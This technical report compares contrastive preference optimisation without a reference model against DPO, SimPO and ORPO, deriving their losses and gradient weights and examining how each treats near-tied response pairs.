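# Contrastive preference optimisation without a reference model, compared with DPO, on near-tied response pairs

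## Preference pairs and how DPO uses a reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better response in each pair. It raises the model's likelihood for the better response relative to the worse one, and measures progress against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) and several related methods use the same kind of data but no reference model. They compare the two responses using the likelihoods of the model being trained.

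Removing the reference model from DPO deletes one number from the loss formula. That number helps determine how strongly each pair affects the model during training, and its effect is clearest on pairs whose responses are nearly tied in likelihood, quality or wording. To judge what is lost by deleting it, we need to know how it got into the formula.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO and derived its loss in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They wanted a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. In their test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning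 algorithm.

### The likelihood of a whole response

A language model works token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σt log π(yt | x, y1 … yt−1)

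Here "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, always means the language model being trained, πθ, where θ denotes its adjustable parameters. The reference model is πref.

A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. None of these can exceed zero, so longer responses usually score lower. If two responses of 50 and 60 tokens both average −1 per token, their log-likelihoods are −50 and −60, and the model gives the shorter one about 22,000 times the probability of the longer one. Some training methods divide the sum by the number of tokens to remove this effect; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood instead.

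Before training on preference pairs, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning on prompts with good responses, minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of those responses, −log πθ(y | x). This makes the demonstrated tokens more probable. The loss includes no bad responses, so it lowers the probability of alternatives only because probabilities must sum to one. The fine-tuned model usually becomes both the starting point for DPO and its reference model.

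### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response yw and a rejected response yl, where the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, which is one reason for collecting such data.

Preference labels can come from different sources. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film-review openings, formed all six pairs per opening, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive text in each pair. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, built pairs for programming tasks from a verified solution and a program that failed at least one unit test. In both cases the label records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

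The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the missing link between size and outcome. It posits a hidden reward r(x, y) for every response and makes the chance of winning depend on the gap:

P(y1 beats y2) = exp r(x, y1) / (exp r(x, y1) + exp r(x, y2)) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

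When the rewards differ by 0.1, the better response wins only 52.5% of the time, so a single label on such a pair is nearly random. DPO uses another property of the formula, which is that adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

### From a KL penalty to the DPO loss

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model, by minimising −log σ(r(x, yw) − r(x, yl)) over the dataset. It then trains the policy to maximise

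E[r(x, y)] − β KL(πθ ‖ πref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log πθ(y | x) − log πref(y | x) over those same responses. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on text that is unlikely under the reference model. A larger coefficient β penalises the same divergence more heavily.

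The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty also keeps the policy's responses varied.

Maximising this objective directly means sampling from the policy throughout training. DPO reaches a loss without sampling, by four steps of algebra.

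**Find the best policy.** For a given prompt, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

π⋆(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is the sum of πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of π⋆ gives β log Z(x) − β KL(πθ ‖ π⋆). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when πθ equals π⋆. The best policy is therefore the reference model reweighted towards high-reward responses, and the reweighting is stronger when β is smaller.

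**Solve for the reward.** The formula for π⋆ is no use for training as it stands, since nobody can sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x) / πref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

**Subtract.** The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one takes the reward gap. What remains is a difference between two log-likelihood leads. Three definitions make it compact:

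- The policy margin is Δθ = log πθ(yw | x) − log πθ(yl | x), the policy's log-likelihood lead for the chosen response.
- The reference margin is Δref = log πref(yw | x) − log πref(yl | x), the same lead under the reference model.
- The relative margin is Δθ − Δref.

For the best policy, the reward gap equals β times the relative margin.

**Fit the labels.** Putting that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each label in terms of the policy. Replacing the unknown π⋆ with the trainable πθ, and choosing θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, produces the DPO loss for one pair:

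L = −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref))

Training averages this loss over the dataset. The quantity β log(πθ(y | x)/πref(y | x)) serves as an implicit reward, replacing the separate reward model. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as close to supervised learning because the data and reference model are fixed and only the policy changes.

In the original derivation of DPO, β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines β as the inverse of that coefficient but writes the same loss. This report uses the original definition.

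### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). The reference model is frozen, so Δref is a constant, and the chain rule gives

∇θ L = −β · w · (∇θ log πθ(yw | x) − ∇θ log πθ(yl | x))

w = σ(−β(Δθ − Δref))

Each gradient descent step moves the parameters in the direction of the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood minus the gradient of the rejected response's. To first order, this guarantees that the margin between the two log-likelihoods grows, but not that the chosen response becomes more likely.

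The factor w is the gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the pair pulls at that moment. It equals the probability, computed from the implicit rewards, that the rejected response would win. When the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, w exceeds one half; as the relative margin grows, w falls towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the language model degenerate. (An appendix to their paper prints the weight with its sign reversed, so that it would grow with the margin. The formula in the main text is the correct one.)

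### One pair in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments. Midway through training, the two models assign these log-likelihoods to a pair:

| | Reference model | Policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −62.0 | −60.0 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Rejected response | −58.0 | −61.0 | −3.0 | −0.30 |
| Lead of the chosen response | −4.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 | +0.50 |

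In the bottom row, the reference margin is −4, the policy margin is +1, and the relative margin is 5. Multiplying the relative margin by β gives 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378.

The policy has already turned a deficit of 4 into a lead of 1, a relative margin of 5, but with β = 0.1 the pair still has more than a third of the maximum weight. Its weight falls to 0.1 only when the relative margin reaches 22. With β = 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the weight falls to 0.1 at a margin of 4.4, which this pair has already passed.

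### Why every pair starts at one half

Cai and colleagues note that the policy is usually initialised from a fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference. At the first training step, Δθ therefore equals Δref for every pair, so the relative margin is zero, the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the weight is σ(0) = 1/2.

In the worked example, the policy margin and the reference margin were both −4 at the first step. A pair with both margins at +40, or both at 0, would have started with the same weight. At this step, DPO gives the same weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly, pairs that it orders wrongly and pairs that are tied in likelihood. Their gradients differ only in the other factor, the difference between the two log-likelihood gradients.

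If the weight is 1/2, the slope of the loss with respect to the relative margin is −β/2, so the size of the first gradient should be proportional to β. Kruzhilov (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, using four values of β spanning a twentyfold range and five random seeds. The ratio of gradient size to β stayed constant to within roughly 2%. Because the measurement averages over a batch, it confirms the scaling with β but not the weight of each pair, which follows from the algebra.

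The weights are equal for only one step. After that, the policy moves away from the reference model at different rates on different pairs, and the weights spread out. Some variants of DPO deliberately restore the equality. The survey by Xiao and colleagues describes TR-DPO, which can periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each replacement resets every relative margin to zero and every weight to one half.

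### An anchor and an offset

The reference model serves two functions in the loss, and removing the model removes both.

One function of the reference model is to keep the policy near its starting point. DPO does this through the gradient weight w, without computing a KL divergence during training. Once the policy has moved far enough from the reference model in the direction of the label, w is small and the pair contributes little to the update. Xiao and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues that found this restraint necessary. When it was very weak, the policy assigned drastically different probabilities to a small set of tokens and its performance broke down.

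The reference model constrains the policy less than the derivation suggests. With one fixed label per pair, the loss always falls as the relative margin grows, so it does not keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference model. The loss is also computed only on responses in the dataset and does not directly penalise drift on other text.

Nor does β control the distance in the simple way its origin implies. A smaller β means a cheaper KL penalty, and one would expect the policy to travel further. In Kruzhilov's runs, with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as expected. At the smallest values, however, the policy barely left the reference model. The reason is the factor β in front of the gradient, which shrinks the steps themselves. Kruzhilov models this by supposing that training on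 a pair effectively stops when the slope β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) drops below some tolerance τ. The relative margin then ends at

(1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

This formula applies when β is greater than 2τ. Its value peaks near β = 4.6τ and falls on either side. At or below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start, so the policy does not change. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which partly hides the effect, but Kruzhilov also found it under AdamW at very small β.

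The reference model also gives each pair its own zero point. The argument of the sigmoid is βΔθ − βΔref, so the reference margin is an offset that differs from pair to pair and stays fixed through training. The weight equals one half when the policy margin matches the reference margin. A reference-free loss of the form −log σ(βΔθ) puts the zero point at a policy margin of zero for all pairs.

The offset corrects for differences in length. In the earlier example with responses of 60 and 50 tokens, if the longer one is the chosen response, the reference margin is −10, almost entirely because of the ten extra tokens. The policy starts with the same margin, so when DPO subtracts the reference margin, training begins from a relative margin of zero. The effects of rare names, long quotations and anything else that makes a response improbable under both models cancel in the same way.

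Subtracting the reference margin can also remove training signal that the policy needs. Yuan and colleagues give an example with a reference margin of −3, a policy margin of −1 and β = 1. The relative margin is +2, so the weight is only 0.119, even though the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. They call this premature satisfaction. The effect is weaker at the default β = 0.1, where the same margins give a weight of 0.45. But real reference margins are often much larger in magnitude. A reference margin of −47 and a policy margin of −1 give a weight of about 0.01 at β = 0.1.

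Negative reference margins are common. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with three reference models based on Llama 3 8B. Stronger reference models gave fewer negative margins, but even a model that had already undergone preference training gave them on about 45% of pairs. The margins compare whole-response log-likelihoods, so a chosen response can have a negative margin merely because it is longer, and the 45% figure does not measure how often the reference model ranks quality incorrectly.

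### Does the equivalence with RLHF still stand?

The equivalence is a mathematical result about an idealised case, and real training departs from that case in at least two ways. A recent paper instead explains the failure with an argument about the reference margin.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Writing Δr for the true reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, the derivation above gives the best policy a margin of Δref + Δr/β. If the reference margin is negative enough, that sum is negative, and the best policy still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. Their theorem holds that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if this never happens, that is, if Δref > −Δr/β for every pair. They found the condition violated on 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct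 at β = 0.1. (They name their remedy constrained preference optimisation and abbreviate it CPO. It keeps the reference model and has nothing to do with contrastive preference optimisation.)

The condition marks a real distinction between pairs, but it does not determine whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the best policy's margin. To prove that the condition is necessary, they take a pair that violates it, raise the policy's margin slightly above the RLHF optimum, and show that the DPO loss falls. But they give each pair one fixed label, and under a fixed label the same small increase lowers the loss on every pair, including those that satisfy the condition.

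The original derivation assumes labels that vary as Bradley–Terry predicts. Let p = σ(Δr) be the chance that a labeller picks yw, and let z = β(Δθ − Δref). The expected loss for the pair is

−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z)

The slope of the expected DPO loss in z is σ(z) − p, which is zero only when z = Δr. The policy margin is then Δref + Δr/β, the RLHF optimum, whether that sum is positive or negative. A single fixed label sets p to 1, so the slope never reaches zero and the loss pushes the policy margin up without limit, whatever the reference margin. DPO's equivalence to RLHF therefore depends on whether the labels carry Bradley–Terry noise. Pairs in which the rejected program fails a unit test, such as those of Cai and colleagues, carry none.

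The condition identifies pairs on which both methods, in the ideal case, settle on a policy that ranks the responses against the label. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this for RLHF and call it the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. The number of these pairs depends heavily on the scale of the rewards, and larger-scale rewards would produce fewer of them from the same text. In Yang and colleagues' measurement, Δr/β averaged 0.20 while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the condition was nearly equivalent to the reference margin being positive. At β = 0.1, that average means a typical reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry, which would make the average pair in the dataset a near-tie in quality.

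Their experiments support a more practical concern, which is that a poor reference model hurts DPO. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and used the damaged model as both starting point and reference. DPO then reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, respectively, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. Their own loss, which adds a margin for each pair, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The comparison includes no RLHF run from the same damaged models, so it cannot show that DPO and RLHF behave differently.

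A sounder objection, raised in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), is that the closed-form optimum assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so some reward functions have no matching policy. If the true reward has one, DPO trained on unlimited Bradley–Terry labels finds the RLHF policy. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest implicit reward available, and which reward is closest depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

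The paper's smallest example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. The starting policy treats all three equally. Most of the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C, and A usually wins, so DPO raises the parameter to fit the labels. This also makes B, the best response, less likely, and the average reward falls below its level before training. RLHF would lower the parameter, because it optimises the average reward directly. No labels are corrupt and the supply of data is unlimited, so the drop in reward comes from the policy, which cannot raise A over C without lowering B.

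## The contrastive loss without a reference model

The CPO loss leaves out the reference model's log-likelihoods and adds a negative log-likelihood term on the chosen response. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) to improve a machine-translation model, and its design is easiest to understand in light of their data.

### Good translations as rejected responses

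Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model built on Meta's Llama 2. It had been trained partly by supervised fine-tuning on human translations, which tends to limit a model to the quality of the translations it imitates. Xu and colleagues checked the quality of human translations from FLORES-200, a multilingual dataset, using two neural metrics that need no human translation for comparison. For translations into English, ALMA's output scored higher than the human version on 73% of sentences by one metric and 60% by the other. For translations out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. In one example, a Chinese sentence mentioned Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The human translator wrote only the initials "CEP", while ALMA and GPT-4 both gave the full name.

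Fine-tuning on the better translations would give the model no examples of what to avoid, so Xu and colleagues built preference pairs. For each source sentence, they scored the human translation, ALMA's and GPT-4's by averaging the two metrics. They used the highest-scoring translation as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected response, and discarded the third. This gave about 20,000 pairs across ten translation directions, and they added a small set labelled by people.

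The rejected translation in a pair can be very good and lack only a minor detail. The training data deliberately includes pairs close in quality to teach the model to reject adequate but imperfect translations.

DPO can train on these pairs, but its reference model takes extra memory and running time. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues looked for a version of the loss that doesn't need one.

### The loss

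For one pair, the CPO loss is

L = −log σ(βΔθ) − log πθ(yw | x)

The first part of the loss, the contrastive term, has the form of the DPO loss without the reference margin, so it depends only on the policy margin Δθ. The second part, the NLL term, is the quantity that supervised fine-tuning minimises. Xu and colleagues weight the two parts equally and set β = 0.1, the default they took from DPO.

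In DPO, β began as the coefficient of a KL penalty. The contrastive term includes no penalty for leaving the starting model. Here β sets how strongly the term pulls on a pair and how quickly that pull fades as the policy margin grows. The gradient is

∇θ L = −β · w · (∇θ log πθ(yw | x) − ∇θ log πθ(yl | x)) − ∇θ log πθ(yw | x)

w = σ(−βΔθ)

The pair from the worked example for DPO has policy log-likelihoods of −60 for the chosen response and −61 for the rejected one. The policy margin is 1, so the contrastive term is −log σ(0.1) = 0.644 and the gradient weight is 0.475. DPO gave the same pair a weight of 0.378 because the policy had already improved on a reference margin of −4.

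The NLL term for this pair is 60, so the two terms have unequal influence even though the formula weights them equally. The NLL term multiplies the chosen response's gradient by 1, while the contrastive term multiplies it by βw, which is below 0.1.

Xu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for dropping the reference model. They describe the contrastive term as DPO with a uniform reference model and prove a theorem that relates it to DPO with an ideal one.

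### What a uniform reference model would be

If a reference model gives both responses the same probability, the reference margin is zero and the DPO loss becomes exactly the contrastive term. Xu and colleagues state that a uniform reference has this effect, but that depends on what the model is uniform over.

The natural reading for a language model is uniform over tokens. At every position, each token in the vocabulary V has probability 1/|V|. A response of n tokens then has probability |V|^(−n), and the reference margin is

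Δref = −(nw − nl) · log |V|

where nw and nl are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log |V| is about 10.4 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Each extra token in the chosen response lowers the reference margin by that amount, so the two reference terms cancel only when the responses have equal length.

Because of this offset, DPO with a token-uniform reference would give almost no weight to pairs in which the chosen response is ten tokens longer, while the contrastive term would still give them substantial weight. Suppose the chosen response has 60 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and the policy averages −1 per token on both. The policy margin is −10 and the reference margin is about −104, so the relative margin is +94. With β = 0.1, DPO would give the pair a weight of about 0.0001, or 0.9999 if the shorter response were the chosen one.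 The contrastive term gives 0.73 and 0.27 for the same two cases.

A reference distribution that is uniform over whole responses cancels out of the DPO loss. No such distribution exists if responses can be any length, since infinitely many responses cannot all have the same positive probability. A length limit solves that problem, and Xu and colleagues capped sequences at 512 tokens. Almost all the probability would then fall on responses of the maximum length, because each additional token multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000. This is a very unrealistic model of language, but the DPO derivation still works.

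The policy's KL divergence from a uniform distribution equals a constant minus the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. With a uniform reference, the RLHF objective therefore becomes the average reward plus β times the entropy, up to a constant. If the labels vary as the Bradley–Terry model predicts and the policy can represent any distribution, the best policy has Δθ = Δr/β, where Δr is the true reward gap. The contrastive term thus corresponds to an objective that discourages a narrow policy but does not keep the policy near its starting checkpoint.

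Length is a problem under the same formula, because two equally good responses should have equal total likelihood however long they are. If the 50-token response has a log-likelihood of −50, the 60-token response must also reach −50, an average of −0.83 per token instead of −1. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* that when the chosen response is longer, training on total log-likelihood makes the model inflate the probabilities of longer sequences, which increases the risk of degenerate text.

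The uniform-reference argument reappears in later work, sometimes with the same length problem. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) correctly write the token-uniform probability as |V|^(−n), but then treat the resulting offset as independent of length because, they argue, chosen and rejected responses come from distinct subsets of the vocabulary. Two answers to one prompt usually share many tokens, however, and the offset in their formula depends only on the two lengths.

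Dividing each log-likelihood by the response's length makes the argument hold even when the two responses differ in length. The token-uniform model gives every response an average log-probability of −log |V| per token, so the reference terms cancel. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) combines a uniform reference with average log-probabilities in this way.

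### An upper bound with an infinite constant

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues uses a different reference model, an ideal policy πw that matches the distribution of the preferred data exactly. It states that the DPO loss with πw as reference, plus a constant C, is never larger than the contrastive term. Minimising the contrastive term would then lower an upper bound on this DPO loss, even though nobody has access to πw.

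The proof sets πw(yw | x) = 1. Write q for πw(yl | x), the ideal policy's probability for the rejected response. The reference margin is then −log q, and the DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + q^(−β) · e^(−βΔθ)). Adding the constant C = β log q gives

log(1 + q^(−β) · e^(−βΔθ)) + β log q = log(q^β + e^(−βΔθ))

Since q is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most log(1 + e^(−βΔθ)), which is the contrastive term.

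The following criticism is an original derivation and comes from none of the papers cited here. Probabilities sum to one, so if the chosen response has probability 1, the rejected response has probability 0. With q = 0, the constant C is minus infinity and the DPO loss is plus infinity, and their sum is undefined. One can still ask what happens as q approaches zero. The term q^β vanishes, leaving

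log e^(−βΔθ) = −βΔθ

Once the infinite constant is out of the way, the theorem places an upper bound on a linear loss. This bound is true, but the two losses behave differently, as these values for β = 0.1 show:

| Policy margin | Linear loss | Contrastive term | Gap | Size of linear slope | Size of contrastive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 3.00 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
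| +30 | −3.00 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The bound is tight only when the policy strongly favours the rejected response. When the two responses are equally likely, the gap is log 2, and the linear loss has a slope of β, twice the contrastive term's β/2. As the policy shifts further towards the chosen response, the gap grows without limit, because the linear loss keeps the same slope while the contrastive term flattens towards zero.

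The loss is linear because of the choice of reference. DPO rewards a policy for exceeding the reference margin, and the reference is normally the policy that training starts from. Xu and colleagues instead use the ideal policy that training aims for. This policy gives the rejected response no probability, so its margin is infinite. The trained policy always falls infinitely short of that margin, which keeps the gradient weight at 1.

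A weaker result survives, and it does not need an ideal policy. The slope of −log σ(z) never exceeds 1 in size, so shifting z by βΔref changes the loss by at most β|Δref|. For any reference model with a finite margin on the pair,

|DPO loss − contrastive term| ≤ β · |Δref|

This gives Xu and colleagues' upper bound with a finite constant, as well as a lower bound. It also shows that the contrastive term approximates DPO well on the pairs whose two responses are nearly equally likely under the reference model.

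How closely the CPO and DPO losses agree depends on the data. At β = 0.1, a reference margin of −47 allows them to differ by up to 4.7, which is large compared with the loss of 0.69 at which every DPO pair starts. Two translations of one sentence probably have much closer likelihoods, because they are short and share much of their wording. An experiment by Xu and colleagues better supports dropping the reference model in translation, because DPO with an added NLL term scored almost as well as CPO.

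### Where the NLL term comes from

Without a reference model, the contrastive term has no anchor. Xu and colleagues add one by minimising the contrastive term subject to a constraint,

E[KL(πw ‖ πθ)] < ε

where πw is again the ideal policy and ε is a small positive number. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ times the divergence, and they set λ = 1. For one prompt, the divergence is

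KL(πw ‖ πθ) = Σy πw(y | x) log πw(y | x) − Σy πw(y | x) log πθ(y | x)

The first sum does not depend on the policy's parameters. If πw puts all its probability on the chosen response, the first sum is zero and the second is log πθ(yw | x). The penalty is then −log πθ(yw | x), which is the NLL term.

The assumption that invalidated the theorem is harmless here, because a response with zero probability under πw contributes nothing to either sum and the divergence stays finite. If the ideal policy instead spread its probability over several good translations, the first sum would still be constant and the second would be the average NLL over those translations.

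The NLL term penalises the policy's distance from the chosen responses, whereas the RLHF penalty measures its distance from the starting checkpoint. The NLL term also reverses the direction of the KL divergence, so it averages over chosen responses in the dataset and needs no sampling from the policy.

Training could not satisfy the constraint as written. If the ideal policy puts all its probability on one 50-token translation, and the trained policy's log-probability on it averages −1 per token, the divergence is 50 nats. Bringing it below a small ε would require the trained policy to produce that exact translation almost every time. Xu and colleagues fix λ = 1, which removes ε from the problem and leaves a steady pull towards the chosen responses.

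Xu and colleagues took the idea for their constraint from *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), which derives a similar term called behaviour cloning (training a policy to imitate recorded actions). The constraint in that paper keeps the policy close to the distribution that produced the data. They narrowed it to the preferred responses.

The derivation does not require the equal weighting. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, write CPO with an adjustable λ on the NLL term. They also give a practical reason for including that term: the contrastive term alone can lower the chosen response's likelihood when two translations differ little.

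Before CPO, a loss called SLiC-HF already combined a pairwise comparison with an NLL term. In Meng and colleagues' notation, it is max(0, δ − Δθ) − λ log πθ(yw | x). The gradient of the pairwise term with respect to the policy margin Δθ is constant until the margin reaches a target δ, then drops to zero. CPO uses a log-sigmoid instead, whose gradient shrinks gradually as the margin grows.

### SimPO and ORPO

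Two other reference-free losses from 2024 compare the responses' average log-probabilities per token, whereas CPO compares their total log-probabilities. The chosen response's average is aw = log πθ(yw | x)/nw, and al is the same average for the rejected response.

SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation, is the loss that Meng and colleagues proposed:

L = −log σ(β(aw − al) − γ)

SimPO has no NLL term. It uses a positive target margin γ, so the gradient weight falls to one half only when the chosen response's average log-likelihood per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. Meng and colleagues found that values of β between 2 and 2.5 and of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight reaches one half at a lead of 0.5 per token. If the two averages are equal, the weight is σ(1) = 0.73, whatever the lengths of the responses. The larger β compensates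 for the division by length, but on a 50-token response, β = 2 still multiplies the total log-likelihood by only 0.04, compared with 0.1 in CPO.

Meng and colleagues chose the average log-likelihood because it resembles the quantity that guides text generation, where no reference model is present. They tested this choice by removing the division by length, which leaves a contrastive term with a target margin and no NLL term. For a model based on Mistral 7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO, which suggests that DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length. These results do not apply directly to CPO, because its NLL term might prevent some of the damage, but Meng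 and colleagues found that CPO's responses were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) added a margin like SimPO's γ to DPO, and performance fell steadily as the margin grew. They concluded that γ helps SimPO because it stands in for a reference model. They treat SimPO as length-normalised DPO with a hypothetical reference whose average log-probability per token is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, by the same amount in every pair. Wu and colleagues attribute γ to a uniform reference, but a model that is uniform over tokens gives both responses the same average, so γ would be 0.

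ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, comes from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*. It converts each average into a typical token probability, p = e^a, and compares the odds p/(1 − p):

L = −aw − λ log σ(log(pw/(1 − pw)) − log(pl/(1 − pl)))

The first part of the loss is an NLL term averaged over tokens, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. Hong and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7B). They designed the loss to replace both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so it can start from a model that has had neither. They were concerned that fine-tuning on chosen responses alone also raises the likelihood of rejected ones.

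Using odds changes the strength of the gradient, because the derivative of log(p/(1 − p)) with respect to the average log-probability a is 1/(1 − p). This factor is 1.6 when a is −1 per token (p = 0.37) and 10.5 when a is −0.1 (p = 0.90). Hong and colleagues write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low, but it increases with the likelihood. Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's comparison is close to a length-normalised contrastive term in which β is replaced by 1/(1 − pl), so the scale varies from pair to pair.

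The main differences between the losses are:

| Loss | Likelihood compared | Chosen response's lead at half weight | NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Total, relative to the reference model | Δref, different for each pair | None |
| CPO | Total | 0 | Total over tokens |
| SimPO | Average per token | γ/β per token | None |
| ORPO | Odds from the average per token | 0 | Average over tokens |

### Other methods called CPO

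The abbreviation is ambiguous even within the literature on preference training. The constrained preference optimisation of Yang and colleagues shares only the initials. Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, use the full name for a different loss. Their method compares one genuine continuation, y1, with K − 1 synthetic ones and minimises

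−log(exp s1 / (exp s1 + … + exp sK)), where sj = β log(πθ(yj | x)/πref(yj | x))

With K = 2, this loss is the DPO loss, including the reference model. The synthetic continuations need no preference labels. Feng and colleagues produced them by sampling from the model, taking continuations from other prompts, replacing some tokens or truncating the genuine text.

Surveys can add to the confusion over the name "CPO". *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has a section on contrastive preference optimisation, but its table of methods credits "CPO" to Guo and colleagues. Some authors also use the name for the contrastive term alone. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, first call that term the CPO loss, then give the version with the NLL term as the final objective.

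## Kinds of near-tied pair and how hard each loss pulls on them

The two responses in a preference pair can be nearly tied in five senses:

| Nearly tied in | Condition | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the policy | Δθ ≈ 0 | Yes |
| Likelihood under the reference model | Δref ≈ 0 | No, the reference model is frozen |
| Change since the reference model | Δθ ≈ Δref | Yes, and it normally holds for every pair at the first step |
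| Judged quality | Graders would score the responses almost equally | No |
| Wording | The responses share almost all their tokens | No |

The gradient weights of DPO and the contrastive term depend only on the likelihood margins. Judged quality affects which response is labelled as preferred, and wording affects the margins and their gradients.

If any two of the likelihood conditions hold exactly, the third does too. When training starts from the reference model, a pair tied under the reference model is also tied under the policy. As training changes the policy, a pair tied under one may no longer be tied under the other. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) scored 4,134 pairs of solutions to maths problems at three points in one training run, basing the score on the current margin. The rank correlation between the early and late scores was below 0.5,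 so a pair that is nearly tied under the policy at step 50 may be far from tied at step 250.

### Tied in one sense, far apart in another

Suppose two equally good summaries have 50 and 80 tokens, and the policy's log-probability averages −1 nat per token on both. Their total log-probabilities then differ by 30 nats. The policy margin is −30 if the label favours the longer summary and +30 if it favours the shorter one.

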